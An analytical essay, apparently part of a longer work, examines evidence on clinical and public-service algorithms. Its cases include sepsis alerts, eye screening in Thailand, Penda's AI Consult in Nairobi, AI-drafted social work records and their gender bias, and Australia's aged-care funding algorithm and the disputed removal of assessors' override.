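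The developers designed this hospital's version of TREWS to alert staff only after the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because doctors wanted something they could check at the bedside. Earlier alerts are more useful according to the arithmetic above, but a doctor who examines a patient and finds nothing wrong is likely to dismiss the alert and trust the next one less. The best time for an alert is after the doctor can verify it and before she would have noticed the problem herself, and for some patients that window may be very short.

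In a 2022 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% lower in relative terms. Those figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. A companion study found that doctors ordered antibiotics almost two hours sooner after promptly confirmed alerts.

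The TREWS study compared flagged patients whose clinicians responded promptly with flagged patients whose clinicians didn't. Scientific American and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* both describe it as a trial, but it didn't compare patients with and without TREWS, and nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly.

Suppose TREWS had no effect. Of 200 flagged patients with sepsis, 100 have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of dying. The other 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk, because they get the right treatment later. Doctors quickly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones.

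| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quickly | 120 | 16 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed quickly | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |

The useless alert now appears to save about four lives per hundred patients. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and for their other conditions, which would remove some of this bias, but patient records don't fully capture how obvious an illness looked. Doctors may also confirm alerts faster on a quieter shift or in a more attentive team, either of which would help the patient anyway. The study could also underestimate the benefit if doctors respond fastest to the patients most likely to die. The result is consistent with TREWS saving lives, but it is better evidence that prompt treatment is associated with survival, which doctors already believed.

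Several of the researchers also had a commercial interest. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded Bayesian Health, a company that sells the technology.

### The nurses who made the phone calls

Duke launched its own model, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in November 2018. Alert fatigue at the hospital had persuaded the team that the doctors and nurses already caring for a patient might be the wrong people to interrupt. They chose the rapid response nurses instead, who travel around the hospital helping with deteriorating patients.

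The model updates each patient's risk every hour. A rapid response nurse reviews the high-risk patients in an app on a tablet or phone and calls the emergency doctor about each one. The doctor decides whether the patient has sepsis, and the emergency staff do the tests and treatment. The nurse then uses the app to track whether the staff complete the steps due at three and six hours. This tracking addressed a problem that prediction could not solve. Duke had found that patients often received some of the recommended treatment but missed the follow-up.

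The nurse's formal task was to pass information from a screen to a doctor, but this meant phoning a busy physician in another department, usually about a patient she had not examined, and implying that he might have missed something. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in Wired's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient and that she "wouldn't have a good answer". Duke's leaders had given explanations low priority when they designed the model, partly because treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever the cause. That was reasonable for deciding on treatment, but it meant the nurse could not tell the doctor the reason for an alert.

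*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 study of the launch, calls what the nurses did next *repair work*. The new system had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to restore them before anyone would act on the scores. They worked out how to present a risk score without seeming to challenge the doctor's authority, and put up with irritation when they got it wrong. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that they also used what they knew about the teams' schedules.

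Nobody had planned for most of this work, so a hospital that bought only the software would not get the work with it. Elish and Watkins also object that such work is undervalued. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because a manager who doesn't know the phone calls require skill may replace them with an automatic message to save money.

Sendak and colleagues describe the launch as a success, meaning that staff used the system in routine care. Their paper sets out plans to evaluate the system but doesn't show that fewer patients died.

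### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time. Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine everyone at risk, so nurses at local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the images away. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google's model could grade these photographs in minutes, about as well as specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics to find out how the model fitted into their work, and published their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

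In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. The developers had made it reject unclear photographs to avoid unreliable grades, which is a sensible safety measure in a laboratory. But only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, and pupils shrink in bright light, which makes clear photographs harder to take. Nurses were annoyed when the system rejected photographs in which they could see the retina well enough. They could retake the photographs, but the flash is uncomfortable and other patients were waiting.

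The internet connection was also slow, and at some clinics an image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. If a clinic screens 200 people in a day and sends one picture of each eye, one after another, uploading alone takes about seven to ten hours. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

A rejected image also created work for the patient. Under the study's rules, anyone whose photograph the system couldn't grade was supposed to see a specialist. For some people, this meant losing a day's pay and travelling to a distant hospital when their eyes might be healthy. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Under the old arrangement, patients waited weeks for the result but didn't have to decide about the journey on the spot. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist could look at an unclear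 image before anyone told the patient to travel.

The model graded images well in a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022. It detected 91.4% of the patients whose sight was in danger, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists looking at the same images, and it was just as good at clearing the others. Even so, 31.5% of the patients needed a referral, some because of an unclear image or poor eyesight. The model shortened the wait for a grade, but hospitals still had to find appointments for everyone it referred.

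### A second opinion during the visit in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians see patients of all ages with almost any complaint. Its AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes as they write. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked, which is a weak safeguard against mistakes they don't know they are making.

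The newer version checks the record automatically when the clinician finishes certain parts of it, such as the history or the diagnosis. It then shows one of three colours. Green means it has found no problem, and yellow means it has advice, which she can open or ignore. Red means it has found a possible danger to the patient. She has to read that advice before going on, but she can still reject it. The patient is usually still in the room, so the clinician can ask another question or order another test. If the advice came an hour later, someone would have to track the patient down.

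In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, Robert Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of more than 5,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

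The tool made much less difference in the first weeks. Clinicians with access to it ended 35% to 40% of their visits with a red warning unresolved, a share similar to that of colleagues whose notes the software checked without showing them warnings. Penda then asked respected clinicians to help their colleagues use the tool, measured how each clinician responded to warnings, and rewarded good use. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with access. They had been able to use the tool from the start, so access alone had not been enough.

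Clinicians also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes, which would be a gain in skill. They may also have learned which details to write down to avoid a warning, and fuller notes would look better to the reviewing doctors even if patients got the same care.

When Penda followed up with patients, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so it takes a very large study to detect a benefit. Penda and PATH, a global health organisation, later set up a randomised trial whose main outcome is treatment failure rather than reviewers' opinions of the notes.

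### Common features and causes

Another deployment has a better comparison group than TREWS. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a system at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, in which remote nurses reviewed the records of high-risk patients before contacting the rapid response team. The researchers compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system and at hospitals still waiting for it. The 30-day death rate was about 16% lower, in relative terms, at hospitals with the system.

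| Deployment | Who deals with the output first | Comparison behind the results |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Doctors and nurses caring for the patient | Promptly confirmed alerts and other alerts |
| Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurses, who phone the doctor | None for patient outcomes in the launch study |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, who contact the hospital's team | Hospitals with the system and hospitals still waiting |
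| AI Consult | The clinician, during the visit | Clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it |

In all four cases, a particular person has to respond to the output and can act on it when it arrives. Someone checks it against other information before the patient's treatment changes. Staff had a say in how the system worked, or the organisation changed how staff used it after the launch. The Thai clinics had a good model but at first lacked some of these conditions. The nurses could do little about a dark photograph taken in a bright room, and they were supposed to respond by sending the patient on a journey the patient might not be able to afford.

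These similarities are suggestive, but they come from a handful of cases, most of them written about because they went well. An organisation that can spend two years designing a workflow probably also has more staff and better managers than one that just switches on the vendor's alert. Some failed systems may have had the same features. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* treats clinicians' involvement in TREWS as a major reason it did better than Epic's model, but acknowledges that the two also differed in their data, definitions of sepsis and institutional support. The comparison therefore can't show how much the involvement contributed.

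Randomised trials give firmer evidence that alerts can change care. Only three of the 11 studies in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, measured real-world outcomes. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

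A trial at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, tested the original Epic model, which had performed poorly in Michigan. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care in which a high score displayed a flag in the record and notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist may have made the difference, since she could prepare the drug while the doctor was still with another patient. But the flag and the notification were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated, and the model may also work better on emergency patients than on people who have been in hospital for days.

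The largest trial to measure deaths tested a much simpler alert. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic sepsis screening in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and reported the results in *JAMA* in 2024. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted rate of death in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower in relative terms with screening. The alert used a standard rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, so a hospital may get much of the benefit without an advanced model. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis from 2022, also links automated sepsis alerts to lower mortality, though less clearly in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. It suggests that machine-learning alerts have some benefit over fixed rules, but this finding comes from comparing different studies.

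Together, these trials support the claim that an alert combined with an organised response can speed up treatment and, on some wards, save lives. They don't show which part of the response is essential. To test Duke's decision to send alerts to rapid response nurses, for example, a hospital would have to randomise alerts from the same model between those nurses and bedside doctors, and count the nurses' time as a cost.

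## AI-written records in social work

A sepsis alert appears at a known time, and a hospital can log whether the doctor confirmed it, dismissed it or left it on the screen. The influence of a written record is harder to trace because several people may use it at different times. When software drafts the note of a home visit, the social worker corrects a few lines and saves it. A manager reads it the following week before approving a care package, a duty worker reads it one night when a neighbour rings, and a court may read it two years later. None of them was at the visit, so they rely on the note as evidence of what happened. Hopkins, drawing on his work in the British public sector, argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a record sets practical limits on what anyone can later decide, review or challenge.

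The social worker approves the AI-written note, but a page may contain forty statements, and her approval doesn't show which ones she checked. The usual measures of reliance on AI don't work here because she didn't write her own version first and there is usually no agreed right answer.

### One sentence on its way to a decision

In an invented example, a social worker visits Mr Hall, an 82-year-old widower, to assess how much home care he needs. His daughter Jean, who comes on Sundays, is in the room. When the social worker asks about washing, Mr Hall looks at Jean and says, "Oh, I get washed all right, when Jean's here."

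| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | "Oh, I get washed all right, when Jean's here" (looks at Jean) | |
| Transcript | I get washed all right when Jean's here. | The look and the pause are missing |
| Summary | Mr Hall reports that he manages washing with support from his daughter. | A condition has become an arrangement |
| Assessment form | Personal care: independent, with family support in place. | "Independent" and "in place" are new |
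| Decision | No paid help with washing | Nobody has asked about the other six days |

The recording contains only sound, so the record will include Mr Hall's stained shirt only if the social worker mentions it aloud, which would be unkind, or types it in afterwards. Transcription can lose more information, especially if he has a strong accent. If the software had transcribed his words as "and Jean's here", the condition would have been lost one step earlier, in the transcript.

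The record can change most at the summary stage, where the language model may drop a remark, merge two or add a connection that nobody made. Here it kept the washing and the daughter but dropped the "when". The form's personal care box then requires a level of need. Human assessors also simplify to fit such boxes, but an assessor who has the original sentence in mind knows what detail she is leaving out.

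The social worker would probably recognise each version as roughly what Mr Hall said, which makes this harder to catch than an outright invention. To catch it, she would have to compare the form with the conversation. If writing up the visit takes her 90 minutes and correcting a draft takes 15, the tool saves her 75 minutes. If she also replays the hour-long recording, it saves her only 15. The council bought the tool to save the 75 minutes, so she is under pressure to correct the draft without replaying the recording, and automation bias makes her more likely to do so.

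Contributors to the discussions behind Lacey's briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence pointed out that a fuller record can help settle a dispute about what someone said. If the council keeps the transcript of a recorded visit, Jean could ask to see her father's exact words, which a handwritten note might not include.

### Writing as part of the reasoning

Social workers do part of an assessment while writing it up, because they have to decide what led to what, put events in order and notice what they don't know. A worker writing up Mr Hall's assessment from her own notes might write "washes with Jean's help", realise she never asked how often Jean comes, and ring Jean in the morning. If an AI draft already contains a finished sentence about family support, she has less reason to wonder how often Jean comes.

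Katri Ylönen, a Finnish lecturer in social work, argued in a newspaper letter reported in Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla* that software picks up what a client says but not that he is visibly unwell and anxious. A colleague who later reads the record may therefore not grasp how serious his situation is. The worker could say aloud what she sees during the meeting, but Ylönen says this doesn't always work, because workers form many of their interpretations only afterwards.

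Participants in Lacey's discussions worried most about students and newly qualified staff, who might start using AI tools before they have learned to record and analyse a case themselves. They also thought a ban could drive staff to use AI without supervision. Some described practitioners using an AI summary after a visit to structure their own reflections, so a summary can prompt thinking as well as replace it.

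Writing their own records does not always help social workers think through a case. Much of this writing consists of copying the same history into different forms, which does not improve their reasoning, and a worker who writes up notes at one in the morning is probably not thinking at her best. Some social workers use the software only for the transcript and write the report themselves, so they still do most of the reasoning. Nobody seems to have compared their assessments with those of colleagues who edit an AI-written draft, so the claim that editing weakens an assessment is plausible but untested.

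### Where the saved hours go

The best reply to worries about lost reasoning is that social workers could spend the time saved with people. According to Parker, only about 20% of a social worker's week is direct contact with people who draw on care, or around seven and a half hours of a 37-hour week. If a tool saved four hours a week and all of them went to visits, contact would rise by more than half. A second visit might well help Mr Hall more than a better-reasoned paragraph about the first.

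Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council area in Scotland, has tried to use the time this way. Its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, described the results in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The council had found that its children and families staff worked nine unpaid hours a week and spent about a third of their time on administration. It then piloted the transcription tool Magic Notes in its adult protection team, which had many vacancies. Morgan said the pilot saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. He told them from the start that he would not use the saved time to cut costs, and he criticised the idea of giving them more cases. Staff also said they felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to stop and write.

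Morgan chose the tool himself and mentioned no comparison team. In February 2026 the council had not yet repeated its study of how staff spend their time, which could show whether the hours saved had gone to families. The council had trained 1,100 people, of whom 300 used the tool regularly, so keen users' savings may not extend to everyone else. In medicine, a study of five American hospitals found a smaller gain. After a year, the doctors who used AI note-taking most saved a little over half an hour a day, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026).

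Other managers have different plans for the time saved. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* mentions one who wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two, which could leave less time to think about each visit. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reports that an AI tool could help replace social care jobs that the county council is cutting. The hours saved would then make up for missing staff, and families would see no more of their social worker than before.

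### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The fullest account of how staff use these tools is a study the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. Its researchers held 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Press reports describe the interviewees as 39 social workers, but Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS webinar that they also included senior managers and outside experts. All the social workers had used the tools, and people who had tried one and given up may be under-represented.

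Most users were enthusiastic about the tools. Some said they had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. One user could see four times as many people in a month. Several had their evenings free again, and Bruff heard from people who were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful. One social worker used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone, beyond the contact the law required.

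The social workers had also found serious errors. One draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker caught the error before it went into the case notes. Others reported "gibberish", and one had seen wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat in children's files. The cat conversation is a trivial error, but it shows that mistakes can get past the person who is supposed to check the draft. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted errors across a set of drafts.

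Several social workers found the drafts "very academic and very formal" and less centred on the person. This matters to people who ask to see their childhood files as adults and want to recognise themselves in them. Morgan expects first-line managers to check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI produced them. These checks should improve the tone, but a record that sounds personal can still be wrong. Removing the signs of AI also removes a clue that might have prompted a later reader to ask how the record was produced.

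Some staff spent an hour checking an AI-written draft, while others skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the case system, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation that summarised the study. Some interviewees saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record. Some councils ruled out AI transcription for statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about mental capacity, while others allowed it in statutory work if the person consented and the worker reviewed the output. Many social workers preferred to use the tools in meetings with other professionals, partly because being recorded can remind people of a police interview.

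The social workers accepted full responsibility for what the software wrote. Parker, an associate director at the institute, objects that they may be taking on risks they cannot assess. She wants councils to reserve part of the saved time for checking instead of treating all of it as an efficiency. This is sensible, but more time would help only with errors that a careful reader can find.

### A bias that one summary can't reveal

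Parker gives a slight but persistent gender bias as an example of an error that is hard to spot. Rickman's (2025) *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* tested for such bias using the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman created gender-swapped versions of the records, changing pronouns and other gendered words but leaving the medical facts alone. Language models then summarised both versions, and he compared the summaries' sentiment, choice of words and themes. A model may word two summaries of the same record differently by chance, but over 617 pairs such differences should largely cancel out. A consistent difference between the male and female summaries would therefore point to bias.

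T5 and BART, both released in 2019, showed some differences by gender. Of the two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 showed none on any measure, while Google's Gemma showed the largest of all four. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language. It played down women's needs more often than men's. *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), LSE's announcement of the study, lists words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" as part of this pattern. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 article, describes a case in which the male version kept its plain language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the female version recast these as emotional sensitivity and anxiety.

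Suppose Mr Hall had been Mrs Hall, and the model had written that she "manages well with her daughter's support", when it would have written that he "is unable to wash without help". Her social worker, who would see only her summary, could check every word against the visit and find nothing false. The bias is visible only when someone compares many summaries, so a council that relies on individual staff to catch errors will miss it, however careful they are. The council or an outside body has to test the model before staff use it. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma suggests that such a test could also help the council choose a better model.

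The 2024 models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about whatever a council is using in late 2026. A newer model may lack the bias or have a different one. Anyone with suitable records can repeat the method on a current model. LSE wrote in its announcement that language models "may be introducing gender bias into care decisions". Rickman did not test that possibility, because the study measured the wording of summaries and nobody used them to allocate care.

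### Reading a whole case file

Ylönen thinks AI would do more good by organising the records social workers already have, for example to show whether a client keeps returning with the same problem. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried something similar with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family normally has a service plan that lists activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could pick out the caseworkers' notes that recorded work on these activities.

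The team had 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases had closed. For the main test, they chose 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. These cases had about 6,000 notes in total. The notes were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the team used a small version of Llama 3.1 that runs on an ordinary computer. They told it to summarise each note, then judge from the summary whether there was progress on an activity. Erina Moon read the same notes and made her own judgements, and asked two colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones.

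The table shows their agreement as a percentage and as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Notes without relevant work that the model counted as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233 to 387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% |
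| 388 to 840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% |

The model did worse on the longer cases, the ones the agency most wanted to understand. Its typical mistake was to indicate progress where Moon saw none. A manager who relied on it could think a family was moving steadily through its plan when the caseworker was dealing with one crisis after another.

Some of the mistakes look fixable, and a larger model with better instructions might avoid many of them. The model counted almost any reference to support in a plan as strengthening a family's "support system". It couldn't tell which parent a note was about, because the researchers had removed the names. It also failed to connect a hospital's initials and the term "Form 1" with mental health treatment. The researchers scored only the final answers, so the figures don't show how often the summary had already left out the relevant detail.

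Other disagreements had little to do with the model. One plan said that the agency would engage two separated parents in working with a family mediator. The parents were at odds, and the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them herself. Moon's colleagues at the agency could judge this in two ways. From a manager's point of view, the caseworker was working outside her role and the plan hadn't advanced. But caseworkers often do such work to build trust with a family, and by that standard it was relevant. Even with a better model, someone would still have to decide which view to take.

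Plans also go out of date. If a court puts a father under house arrest, he can no longer work on his visits with his children, and caseworkers write about other matters. In the longest cases, the share of notes about planned activities fell in the second half and recovered only briefly when caseworkers drew up a new plan. Software that measures progress against the old plan would not count some of the most urgent work as progress.

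Moon and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot and should not" replace the decisions of frontline workers. "Should not" is reasonable, but they tested only one small model from 2024, on closed files, which is weak evidence for "cannot". The evidence better supports their more modest suggestion that such a tool could point out where notes have drifted from the plan, at least in shorter and simpler cases, though experienced caseworkers are least likely to need it for those.

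### Effects on decisions and people

Councils mostly measure hours saved, assessments completed and the length of waiting lists, according to CASCAIDr's summary. The Ada Lovelace Institute found almost no systematic evidence on whether AI transcription changes the quality or fairness of decisions, or how people experience their care. Participants in Lacey's discussions said that time savings are easier to demonstrate than effects on people's wellbeing or on whether their problems get worse. Lacey's briefing draws on six discussions and one session attended by 54 people, and he says it isn't formal research.

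Evidence from the people assessed is even scarcer. Meers and colleagues describe public views of these tools as "heavily underexplored", and such views would not show how the tools affected anyone's care. Morgan says families in Dumfries and Galloway find the tool encouraging and trust its accuracy. But they gave that opinion to a service they depend on, and most would have no easy way to check the record.

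A lack of complaints doesn't show that AI-written records are accurate either. In Ontario, the Auditor General found that the province had approved AI note-taking systems for doctors that produced incorrect, invented and incomplete notes. Officials replied that they had no reports of harm to patients from the roughly 5,000 doctors using such tools, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. But people can only report errors they notice. If Mr Hall gets no help with washing, neither he nor his social worker is likely to realise that this happened because the word "when" was missing from his record.

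AI drafts should be compared with the notes that social workers write now. Parker accepts that the drafts may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better. Mr Hall's social worker, working from memory, might have left out the conversation about washing altogether.

A council could find out by recording a set of assessment visits, with consent, and having one group of social workers write their own notes while another edits AI drafts. Managers who didn't know which notes were which would then decide how many hours of care to offer, as would an experienced assessor who had sat in on every visit. If the AI drafts tended to lose details like Mr Hall's "when", managers reading the edited drafts would offer fewer hours than the assessor did. The other group's notes would show whether social workers lose as many details on their own.

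## The power to depart from the output

The manager who gave Mr Hall no help with washing could have rung the social worker and changed her mind. But in Australia, people who assess older people at home may not change the results of the program they use, even if they think those results are wrong. Since 1 November 2025, they have entered their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which returns a level of home-care funding and a place in the queue.

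A professional has *formal power* to depart from an output if the law and the software both allow it. She has *practical power* if she also has time to do it and her managers won't penalise her. Having to type a reason for every override reduces her practical power, and so does fear of being blamed if an override goes wrong.

Most professionals also have power over the input. They have to decide, for example, whether a man who gets washed "when Jean's here" counts as needing help, and the result may depend on that decision. An agency can issue a new manual that removes their formal power to depart from the output, but they keep some control over the result as long as they fill in the form.

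### How Australia sets home-care funding

Support at Home, the Australian government's home-care programme, began with eight ongoing funding levels, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office, describes the tool that assigns people to these levels as a rules-based algorithm, so it isn't machine learning. A second algorithm sets each person's priority for funding.

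The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains how the funding algorithm works. The algorithm starts with what the person can and can't do, then accounts for how well their current arrangements meet their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors", which make their care more complicated than that of someone with the same abilities and help. The assessor's answers can include results from 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory and continence. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two steps but not the third, which consists of regression equations, statistical formulas whose weights come from past data.

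An official called an assessment delegate formally approves the funding level, but must apply the criteria in the rules. The department interprets these criteria as allowing no ongoing level except the one the algorithm produces. Senator Paul Scarr objected in *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026) that the rule cited in the official guidance doesn't mention overriding. But a rule that fixes the criteria for every level can leave the delegate no room to override the algorithm without saying so.

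The software still has an override button because assessors need it to recommend short-term programmes, end-of-life care or a nursing home. If an assessor uses it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, the software prompts her for a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing monitors such overrides and raises them with her employer as part of contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted.

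Assessors had little warning. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove the override. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors were still told they could use clinical judgement to correct the results. It also reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of the group's intentions. The department prepared notes for calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. It expected to be asked how anyone could know that the results would be right, in a question beginning "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

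### What 22,000 assessments could show

Those assessments came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data for the department and mainly considered whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said an important limitation of its opinion was that a person might still make the final decision. Its remit did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It also advised running any such system for a period before letting it determine funding.

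Some of the data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of people completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to.

This doesn't show that the algorithm is inaccurate. A sample of 22,000 is large for fitting equations of this kind, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department told the Ombudsman it had also drawn on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. But having many assessments doesn't establish whether people given a certain level of help then managed at home. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies have tested how well the tool's results predict the services people use or what happens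 to them. The article also argues that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, but this criticism is weaker because errors in separate tests can cancel out.

### Complaints and a vote in the Senate

People made 989 requests for review in the five months after the launch, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition MP. That is about fourteen times as many a month. Requests would probably have risen somewhat even with a perfect algorithm, because the programme was new and in the news.

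The Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those they ruled on. The other requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The 59% isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people with the most obviously wrong results are the most likely to ask for a review. The figures also don't show whether reviewers disagreed with the algorithm or found a wrong answer on the form.

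Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members benefit when their clients get more funding, but families complained too. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) mentions a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten or eleven months despite her considerable needs.

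In June 2026, The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that the government had left human oversight out of a quick review of the priority rules. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent David Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it with their support on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Labor, the governing party, voted against it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised a mechanism of his own instead.

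The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and in November a Senate committee was still asking for the law to be changed. The government's alternative, which should start in January 2027, would let assessors refer to the department a result they think is wrong, but only in exceptional circumstances. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

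### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about federal agencies. In a report published on 26 October 2026, he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, he found that the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, published algorithms and a way to seek review, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the department had also failed to check whether all assessors had the required clinical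 qualifications.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model", because independent experts could examine its equations. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the equations were readable but outsiders didn't have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, though Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

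He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* says in its account of his findings that many results were inappropriate, which goes further than anything he measured. His criticism doesn't depend on the error rate, since a department can act unreasonably by failing to explain even a correct decision. But the error rate matters for the remedy, because an override improves decisions only if assessors are right often enough when they disagree with the algorithm, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Nobody has published evidence on whether they are.

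Anderson nevertheless recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower referral route, which Anderson doubted would be enough. The Senate committee's interim report in November also asked for a change in the law to let people intervene at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

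### The case for consistency

The government's best argument for a fixed formula is fairness. Suppose two widows have the same arthritis, the same steep stairs and no family nearby, but a generous assessor visits one and a strict assessor visits the other. If the assessors have discretion, one widow may get thousands of dollars a year more than the other without justification, and neither will know. A fixed formula gives them the same funding, provided the two assessors record the same answers.

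Discretion also tends to help people who can argue their case. A daughter who is a lawyer can press an assessor to reconsider, while a man with poor English and no visitors may not know he can ask. Limiting discretion can reduce unequal treatment, as the default for high scores seems to have done in Pittsburgh.

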